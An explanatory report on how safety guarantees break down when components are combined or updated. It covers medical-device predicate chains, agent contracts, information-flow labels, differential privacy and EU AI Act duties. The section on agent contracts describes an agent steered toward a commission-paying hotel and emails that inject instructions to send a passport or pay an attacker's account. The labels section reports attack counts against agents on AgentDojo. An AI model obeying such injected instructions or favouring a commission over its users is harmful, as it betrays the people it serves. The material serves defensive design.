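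There are good reasons to allow small losses. A new version may be cheaper or faster, and proving that it is at most slightly worse takes less evidence than proving that it is better. The Statistical Gödel Machine doesn't allow small losses, which protects its chosen objective from drift, but other important qualities can still get worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts agents that score below their parents, although it can return to better ones in its archive.

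Comparing every version with a fixed baseline prevents the 20-point decline, because version 40 must still be within 0.5 points of the original. But it doesn't protect later gains. If the first 20 versions raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, the next one can fall to 79.5% and still pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Drug researchers call this kind of drift "bio-creep", and it can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. The simulations scored a medical classifier on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on one score if it was better on the other.

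In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two scores took turns. Any two successive changes therefore left both scores 1.25 points lower. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then got worse for ten, better for ten, and so on. The table shows average sensitivity at the end:

| Compare each new version with | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
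| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, and keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against every approved version did well in both simulations, while testing against the predecessor failed in the first and testing against the original failed in the second. The clinic could get much of the same protection by comparing each new version with both the current version and the best one so far.

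The last rule in the table used a rolling risk budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 steps. A test's share of the budget became available again once the test left the window. This avoids a permanent halt, but the limit allows about two bad approvals over 150 steps. The rule also delays good changes. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under this rule, 77.1% when testing against the predecessor and 79.0% when accepting everything.

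No comparison is reliable if conditions change quickly enough. In another simulation, two versions kept switching places as the better one, and the rule that tested each proposed change against every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for making no changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also warns that earlier methods for controlling errors over many approvals work only if the data keep the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

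### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Medical devices are a real example of approval by comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as a predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, so the comparisons can form a chain.

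In 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates and found 95 different devices. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the chain led back to three hip implants from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because their patients were much more likely to need repeat surgery.

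DePuy eventually recalled the ASR XL too. Leland Kim reported for the University of California that metal-on-metal hips often had repeat surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hips.

The chain had no sound starting point. Each comparison could be reasonable without establishing whether the first devices were safe. This differs somewhat from the drift in the simulations, since nobody has shown that each generation was slightly worse than the one before.

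The implant also had what Ardaugh and colleagues call a "split predicate". Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its head each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. Even three safe predicates would not have shown that the combination was safe, for the same reason that separate reviews of P1 and P2 missed the clinic's leak.

The law made the problem worse because the FDA had to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. A device that its manufacturer had withdrawn voluntarily could still serve as a predicate. In lineage terms, a flaw found in an ancestor had no effect on its descendants' status. Ardaugh and colleagues supported a registry of withdrawn devices and the reasons for their withdrawal.

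An Australian registry revealed the fault by comparing the ASR with all other conventional total hip replacements. The ASR's higher rate of repeat surgery became evident after nine months. In early 2013, FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* proposed requiring metal-on-metal hips to go through the stricter premarket approval process, for which manufacturers normally have to provide clinical data.

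### Predicates of AI devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) as well. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 used 510(k), and public summaries identified the main predicate for 155.

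Those 155 devices had 141 different main predicates, of which 50 (35.5%) did not use machine learning. A 2023 study of predicate networks found a similar pattern among AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. Only 14 of the 141 predicates were used for more than one new device. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, which leaves little time for problems to emerge before a device becomes the standard for the next one.

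Almarie and colleagues looked back only one generation, so their figures don't show how many of these chains begin with a discontinued or poorly tested product. Performance would often be hard to compare using the FDA summaries, since only 29.2% reported both sensitivity and specificity.

Some new devices resemble their predicates much more closely than others do. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* compared intensive care products with their predicates and found mostly small differences, such as an improved algorithm or an added source of data. But three had predicates intended for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

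Clearance is therefore weak evidence of benefit to patients. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that 97.1% of 1,016 AI devices came through 510(k) and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%. A newer paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) has an even starker count in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The lack of trials doesn't show that the devices are harmful, but a long line of cleared ancestors can't replace the missing evidence.

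### The case for clearance by comparison

The process can reasonably be defended because a predicate gives reviewers more than a score to match. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate also establishes the new device's product class, the special controls that apply, and the safety and effectiveness information needed for the comparison. Special controls are requirements for a type of device, such as particular tests, so they can act as a partly fixed baseline. A submission may also include clinical studies.

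Comparison also lets reviewers concentrate on what has changed. If a manufacturer alters one step in a well-understood scanner, a new trial of the whole machine might delay a useful improvement and reveal little. In 2024, the median time for an AI device to get through 510(k) was 151 days, compared with 372 days for De Novo, the route for new types of device without a suitable predicate. Part of that gap probably reflects how new the De Novo devices were, but patients who would benefit still have to wait longer.

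I think the defence works when the predicate has a good record in use, the change is small and the new device keeps the predicate's purpose. The ASR XL failed the first condition because its oldest ancestors had poor records. Its combination of features was also new. Checking whether every ancestor was still considered safe would have caught the poor records but not the risk from the new combination.

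### Predetermined change control plans

AI software can change much faster than an implant. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes and the method for checking them. If the FDA approved both, the manufacturer could make those changes without a new review each time.

This idea developed into the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer uses to seek advance authorization for specified updates. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). They suggest that manufacturers may be unsure how to implement the plans, and note that the guidance was still new.

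Whether a plan prevents drift depends on the comparison it requires. If each update only has to be nearly as good as the previous one, a manufacturer could go from version 1 to version 40 and lose 20 points without returning to the FDA. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 proposal gave no specific designs for the checking method. A sound plan would name the versions to compare against, the data to use, the total error allowed, and the point at which a full review replaces automatic approval.

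The clinic could write a similar plan for its agent, under which changes to a transfer's schedule need no separate review if the files still arrive correctly. P3 would pass because it changes only the schedule. The plan would stop P3 only if it also required a check of the folder's contents.

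## Guarantees that still hold after components are joined

P2's "low" rating was valid only while the folder contained nothing but logs, and the clinic did not store that condition with the rating. A guarantee can survive composition if it states the conditions it depends on, so that someone can recheck them as the system changes, or if it does not depend on what else the system contains.

### Contracts

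*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's inputs and G is a guarantee about its outputs. The component has to satisfy G only when A is true.

The reviewers' reasons for their "low" ratings supply the assumptions for two contracts:

| Proposal | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | The folder stays inside the clinic | The folder holds contact details after each nightly run |
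| P2 | The folder holds no personal data | The folder goes to the support firm every week |

Before joining proposals P1 and P2, a program checks each one's guarantee against the other's assumption. P1's guarantee contradicts P2's assumption, so the program rejects the join. P2 also breaks P1's assumption, and the program would find the conflict whichever proposal arrived first.

The general rule for joining two contracts is

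A = (A1 ∧ A2) ∨ (A1 ∧ ¬G1) ∨ (A2 ∧ ¬G2)

G = (G1 ∨ ¬A1) ∧ (G2 ∨ ¬A2)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The last two terms of A describe cases that a correct component never produces, so including them does no harm. Let x mean that the folder holds personal data and y that the folder leaves the clinic. P1's contract is then (¬y, x) and P2's is (¬x, y). The joint assumption works out as "neither x nor y", while the joint guarantee is "x or y, or both". No surroundings can make both true, so the contracts are incompatible.

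*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the composition of contracts that fit together as the strongest contract the system satisfies if each component meets its own. The clinic could then rely on the joint guarantee without testing every combination.

A new version of a component refines the old one if it needs no extra assumptions and still provides every guarantee the old one did. It can then replace the old version without a fresh check of its neighbours. P3 refines P2 because it makes the same assumption about the folder and its hourly transfers include the weekly one. P3's reviewer could safely approve it as long as P2's assumption still held.

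Engineers can also work backwards from a goal. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) treats delegation as a "quotient", the least demanding contract for the missing part that still achieves the goal when joined with the existing parts. If the goal is that no personal data leaves the clinic and P2 is already in place, the quotient requires everything else to keep personal data out of the folder. The clinic would then calculate its "only logs" rule rather than guess it.

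*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. It distinguishes this result from contract failures because no component in its example violates its guarantee. That is also true of P1 and P2. But a contract check covers assumptions as well as guarantees, so it can catch this kind of harm if somebody has written down the relevant assumption or the forbidden outcome.

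### Missing and circular assumptions

If neither author had recorded an assumption, P1 and P2 would both have met their contracts and the program would have found no conflict. A stronger guarantee can reveal a missing assumption. If P2's contract had guaranteed that no personal data would leave the clinic, nobody could have proved this from P2's code without adding an assumption about the folder.

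Circular assumptions are harder to notice because every component has a written contract. Suppose the export copies only the fields in the last transfer, and the transfer sends only the fields in the last export. Each is guaranteed to contain no contact details as long as the other contains none. If contact details get into either one, both will keep passing them on without violating their contracts.

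Circular reasoning is harmless if it has a sound starting point. If the first export is clean, and each step is clean whenever the previous one was, then every later step is clean too. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular assumptions so that each agent can rely on the others to meet their obligations while meeting its own. Such a method must rule out the case where every agent fails but every contract still counts as met.

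### Contracts for AI agents

An AI agent may not do what its contract requires, so recent work checks its actions as it runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization, and the agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit. The system tracks failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. At the clinic, this would show engineers that P2's code was working and that the folder had changed.

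*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to submit a mathematical proof before each action, showing that the action keeps every clause of the contract. A program called the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the Airlock checks its proof, and checking a proof is easy even when finding one is difficult.

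One example is an agent that arranges a family's trip. It can commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's employer a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5, below the minimum. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this and the booking without having to recognize the attack or the bribe.

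A clinic could adopt a clause that allows contact details to go only to approved recipients. P2's first transfer after P1's nightly run would then fail, because nobody could prove that the folder was free of contact details. If every action preserves a clause, the clause holds after any number of actions, whereas if each acceptance has a small chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows with every acceptance.

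The proof depends on an accurate description of the tools. If the description wrongly stated that the folder could hold only logs, the agent could prove that the transfer was safe. The guarantee also excludes any component that reaches the folder without going through the Airlock, because Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract.

Other contracts allow for agents that comply only some of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out when one agent can safely hand work to another. The first agent's results must satisfy the second's preconditions, even after the first has recovered from an error, and the two agents' rules must not conflict. The usual next step, multiplying the agents' success rates, assumes that the agents fail independently.

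Bhardwaj and colleagues used 18,000 two-agent tasks to test the assumption that agents fail independently. When both agents ran the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. They report that same-model agents met their contracts about 61% of the time, so if failures were independent, both would have failed in only about 24% of those cases. Using a different model for one agent reduced the association between failures, but choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

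As with other shared causes, this overlap makes the multiplied figure too cautious if every agent must comply and too optimistic if the agents back one another up. Without assuming independence, there may be no useful guarantee, because four agents that each comply 75% of the time might never all comply at once. Measuring how often groups of agents succeed together can strengthen the guarantee. In one four-stage system, adding data on groups of three to data on pairs raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25% to 41%. The result applies only to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement that the researchers tested.

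Each proposal therefore needs a record of its assumptions and guarantees, the folders and other resources it shares, and the evidence that it meets the contract. For an AI component, the record should include the model version and the tasks used to test it.

Authors can't record an assumption they don't know they are making, and this is a more serious problem than the effort of writing contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair a contract that requires the wrong thing, and they suggest reviewed templates for common operations such as payments and document access. A template for outgoing transfers would have required P2's author to state what the source may contain.

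### Information labels

Labels attach restrictions to the data itself, so the restrictions apply even to components that haven't been designed yet. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES, in which one kind of label lists who may read the data. Anything made from several sources gets a label listing only the people who may read all of them. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Data can be sent through a channel only if everyone who would receive it is on the list.

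Here is the clinic's data under these rules:

| Step | Who may read the data | Who receives it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 copies contact details to the folder | Staff | Staff | Allowed |
| P2 sends a folder of logs | Staff and the support firm | The support firm | Allowed |
| P2 sends the folder after P1 has run | Staff | The support firm | Blocked |

In the last row, the transfer combines contact details, which only staff may read, with logs, which both staff and the firm may read. Only staff may read both, so the transfer stops. P3 would attempt this transfer 168 times a week and fail each time. Neither reviewer has to know about the other proposal, because joining more data can remove readers from the list of permitted readers but never add any.

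A result's label has to stay with it after the agent's session ends. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system that stores each result with its label and restores the label whenever a later request uses the result. In the paper's example, an agent reads an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number on Monday, and the user asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday. Without a stored label, the agent could treat the untrusted account number as safe.

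### What labels cost in completed tasks

The invoice involves another kind of label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES uses both kinds. Once untrusted text enters an agent's conversation, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks the agent from consequential actions such as sending money. To avoid this, it puts untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading.

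Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
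| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally across the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with label checks. FIDES stopped every attack, although Costa and colleagues discounted three that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. In comparison, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent.

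Label checks similarly reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed, from 53.0% to 29.0%. When the tasks involved several linked requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of this loss came from blocking actions that depended on untrusted data. FIDES, too, used only the trust labels to decide what to hide in variables. The clinic's problem concerns who may read data, so these figures are a poor estimate of how much labels would reduce task completion there.

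Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions. They counted the tasks an agent could finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without approval, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%.

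Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and rules that apply, so that the model can look for a permitted way to complete the task. The user can also approve a source of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten chores, one approval can cover all ten. But that approval matters more, because a user who carelessly trusts a malicious email would let all of its instructions through.

### When labels spread too far

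After P1 runs, the support firm also stops receiving the logs it needs, because the transfer treats the whole folder as one item. This is called label creep, and it can make a secure system useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. Each main experiment used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on, and the researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

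With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal arrangement, and a ring raised it by about 3. Direct links between all the agents matched the ideal, but they become harder to monitor as agents are added, since 5 agents have 10 possible links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented the spread entirely.

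Gregory and colleagues ran no language models and gave their simulated agents no way to remove a label. They also counted every sensitive call as a loss, although clinic staff can routinely work with labelled contact details without problems. The simulation is better evidence of which arrangements spread labels than of how much useful work a real system would lose.

They conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. The clinic could add a step that removes contact details from the folder and marks the result as suitable for the firm. Reviewers would have to examine that step closely, because a mistake in it would defeat the guarantee. Labelling each file separately would be safer where possible, since P2 could still send the log files without the contact details.

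Every proposal needs a record of the data it reads and writes, the labels on that data, who receives each output, and who approved any relaxation. Some tools will have no labels. *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of sources whose labels are still unknown and allows an action only if it would pass once those labels were filled in. Provenance can also help with labeling. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signed code change from an authenticated maintainer might justify a less restrictive label.

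Labels cover only some of the ways information can escape. FIDES tracks the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from its choices. If an agent contacts the support firm only when a particular patient books, the firm learns about the booking even from an empty message. Reader labels also do not prevent the wrong price in the cache or the overloaded database.

### Differential privacy

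Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published results. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

ε is the limit on privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105.

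The clinic could get this guarantee by adding random noise that averages about 10 in size to its weekly patient counts before publishing them. Sending the folder wouldn't meet the guarantee for any finite ε, because the folder contains exact contact details.

Privacy loss is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. When a clinic publishes several results, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Basic composition therefore adds the limits on privacy loss (ε), and 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each have a total limit of ε = 10.

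Advanced composition gives a lower total for many queries. Each query's loss can reach 0.1, but its average is at most about 0.0105, and the ups and downs partly cancel. If the clinic accepts an added failure probability of δ′, the limit for k queries is

ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

For 100 queries and δ′ = 0.00001, this is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.85.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total |
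| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

The advanced formula gives a lower total only when there are about 29 or more queries, and the clinic can use whichever total is lower. Both totals hold even if someone chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, provided each answer uses fresh noise.

With these totals, a reviewer would have seen that P3 would increase privacy loss as well as change the schedule. Publishing the noisy count hourly instead of weekly would raise the weekly total from 0.1 to 16.8 under basic composition, or to about 8.0 under advanced composition.

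The guarantee composes because it covers every possible dataset and anything else an observer might know. Later components can't increase the loss unless they use the original data again. Most AI harms have no comparable measure. P1's contribution to the leak is zero without P2 and €50,000 with it, so P1 has no useful figure of its own. A worst-case figure would have to cover everything that any future proposal might do with the folder, and would probably be too high for the clinic to accept any proposal.

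A few other quantities work this way, such as database connections. If the software enforces a hard cap on each proposal's connections, the clinic can add up the caps and refuse any proposal that would overload the database, without knowing what the other proposals do.

For each release, the clinic must record ε, δ, the dataset and whether the guarantee covers all of a patient's data or only one appointment. It must log all releases from the same data in one shared ledger, because two teams with separate ε limits of 5 could otherwise reach a total of 10 without either noticing.

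A large total gives only a weak guarantee. A limit of 5.85 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 350, and a limit of 10 by about 22,000. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller, but the clinic can't count on that. It could keep the basic total for 100 queries to 1 by using ε = 0.01 for each, but that would require ten times as much noise.

### Safety cases assembled from parts

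A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers usually write one by hand, which is too slow for software that changes every day. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, proposes to assemble the argument automatically from claims about data, models and tools. Each claim has six fields:

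| Field | Example for an image classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Property | Robustness to deliberately altered images |
| Description | The same claim in plain language |
| Metric | Accuracy under a standard set of attacks |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A hash of the model and a link to the test log |
| Context | The model design, dataset and software version |

Zhao defines three operations on these claims. Propagation carries a claim through a change to an artifact and may replace it with a different kind of claim. For example, a dataset may pass a yes-or-no check that it contains no personal information. After a model is trained on that dataset, the new claim is a score between 0 and 1, measured by testing how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data.

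Aggregation combines claims about parallel components. If two models with robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower value, 0.6, and calls this conservative. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, its value could be as low as 0.4, because their errors might never overlap.

Dependency makes one claim rely on others. In Zhao's example, a chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its data is accurate and its search tool finds the right documents. The formula makes these conditions necessary, but Zhao's sample code treats them as sufficient. It accepts the claim after checking them, even though a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport it.

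The evaluation is a walk-through of one chatbot with illustrative figures. The chatbot starts with 8,000 documents that have an accuracy of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule takes a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for a document chosen at random. If half of users' questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 0.875.

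The system then checks that training finished properly, and a monitor checks samples of the chatbot's answers after release. The monitor alerts engineers when factual errors pass 3% and restores the previous version when they pass 4%, so a rise from 2% to 5% triggers both. Zhao doesn't compare the framework with another method or report how many real faults it caught.

When an artifact changes, the framework saves time by rechecking only the claims that depend on it. At the clinic, the framework would recheck P2 after a change to P1 only if the graph showed that both used the folder.

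The rules for combining claims also depend on the judgment of the people who choose them. P1 could carry the claim "only staff can open the folder" and P2 the claim "the transfer contains only logs". Both claims were true when their reviewers made them, and a rule that takes the lower of two true values gives "true", so the framework would approve the leak.

Zhao replies to a similar concern that organisations can choose stricter rules, send conflicting evidence to a person, and require a signed expert review where no simple measurement exists. These measures help when somebody has noticed a conflict. The clinic would also need a claim about the assembled software, based on a test such as the one using a made-up patient.

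Each proposal would need the six fields. For any calculated value, the clinic should also store the rule and the hashes of its input claims. If engineers later learn that a rule was too generous, they can find every approval that relied on it.

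## Who is responsible for assessing the assembled system

A test with a made-up patient would have revealed the clinic's leak, but someone had to be responsible for running it. Rules on AI and software impose three separate duties: to keep records, to pass information to others, and to assess the assembled system. Every organisation involved can keep good records and share them without anyone assessing the whole system.

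### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed requirements cover high-risk AI systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

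The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

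| Provision | Kind of duty | Who has it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12 | Record | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically, including events that help identify a substantial modification |
| Article 25 | Pass on information | Providers and their suppliers | Share what another provider needs in order to comply |
| Article 9 | Assess | Provider | Identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life |
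| Article 43(4) | Assess again | Provider | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification |

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this check itself.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to assess a whole. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, so labelling each hazard "low" is not enough. But the article applies to a single AI system and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The "possible interaction" it mentions is between the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, not between the system's components.

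Article 72 goes a little further by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. A shared folder is not an AI system, so a provider could meet this duty and still miss a leak like the clinic's.

The logs under Article 12 cover what a system does when it runs, not what its developers built it on. Similar logs at the clinic would show each hourly transfer but not that P3 came from P2.

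### A hospital with four connected systems

An update to one AI system can change the risk of another that nobody has modified. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk from surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, partly based on A's estimate.
- System C watches for deterioration after surgery and uses A's risk class to set its alarm thresholds.
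- System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output.

Each system has passed its own conformity assessment. A's provider then recalibrates A on newer data, under a plan it declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

In a hypothetical example, A classifies patients as high-risk if their chance of a serious complication is at least 10%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 11% to 9%. C now raises an alarm only after a larger change in that patient's vital signs. C's provider tested its alarm thresholds with risk classes from the old version of A, so C may work less well even though its code hasn't changed.

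A's update is probably not a substantial modification, because A's provider planned for it. Nobody has modified the other systems. A's provider may not know that C uses A's risk classes, and C's provider may not hear about the update. The hospital can find out both facts, but it does not have to repeat the vendors' assessments. Its main duties as a deployer are to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and report risks.

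The Commission may treat several AI systems as one when classifying them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines do this when the systems have a combined purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about an individual. The same principle covers AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. This stops a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting one system into parts.

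It is still unclear who the provider of the combined system would be. The hospital is a plausible candidate if it connected the systems and put the result into service under its own name, but it may have thought of itself only as a customer. Schnurr finds it hard to say where the substantial modification occurs in such a system or how to divide responsibility for it. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to collect feedback, so they were open to revision.

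### When another organisation becomes the provider

Responsibility under the Act can move. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the Omnibus amendments, lists three ways for a distributor, deployer or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
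- It changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. The amended article requires it to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give targeted access for testing where relevant. The original provider doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

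Schnurr finds no direct duty requiring an organisation that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may not know that anybody needs its help. Suppose a retailer adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's maker might know that it misreads career breaks, but the retailer might not know to ask about this.

The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. This rule may not help much in the hospital example, because the hospital connected A and C, and their providers may have no contract with each other. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly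 that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

AI agents make the roles harder to apply. An agent with access to a company's files might compare job applicants as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr argues that the rule on changed purposes does not suit this case, because it assumes somebody chose the new purpose.

### Do many small changes trigger a new assessment?

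Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or change the system's purpose from the one the assessment covered. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

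Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists men 2 percentage points more often than equally qualified women when its provider first assesses it. The provider then retrains the tool 12 times, which it had not planned for in the assessment, and each retraining widens the gap by half a point.

| Reading of the definition | What the provider compares | Result after 12 retrainings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | Each version with the one before | The gap never grew by more than 0.5 points at once, so there may be no new assessment |
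| Cumulative | The current version with the one first assessed | The gap grew from 2 points to 8, so a new assessment is probably necessary |

The separate reading is based on the words "a change", which suggest that a single update must affect compliance. It also suits the way developers work, since a full assessment after every minor update would discourage improvements.

The cumulative reading relies on the definition's reference to the initial assessment. That assessment covered a tool with a 2-point gap, and nobody has assessed one with an 8-point gap. Schnurr traces the Act's concept to the Commission's Blue Guide on EU product rules, where the test is whether a product has moved outside its original risk assessment. This supports the cumulative reading, though the Blue Guide is not binding.

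The two readings lead to similar conclusions if the provider has set a fixed limit. Suppose the initial assessment limits the gap to 5 points. The sixth retraining brings the gap to exactly 5, and the seventh brings it to 5.5. The seventh is a single change that affects compliance, even though it is no larger than the others. The readings differ most when a requirement has no numerical limit, and the Act often requires only an "appropriate" level of something, such as accuracy.

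Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, so the way the provider writes the plan can determine whether a retraining counts as one. If the plan allows each retraining to widen the gap by up to 1 point, it covers all 12. The same weakness lets medical devices drift through a series of approvals. If the plan instead caps the total gap at 3 points, the third retraining falls outside it. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment.

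Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, which oversees parts of the Act for the Commission, could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would increase the burden on companies. His proposal implies that the Act may not already clearly require such a check. When he wrote in June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

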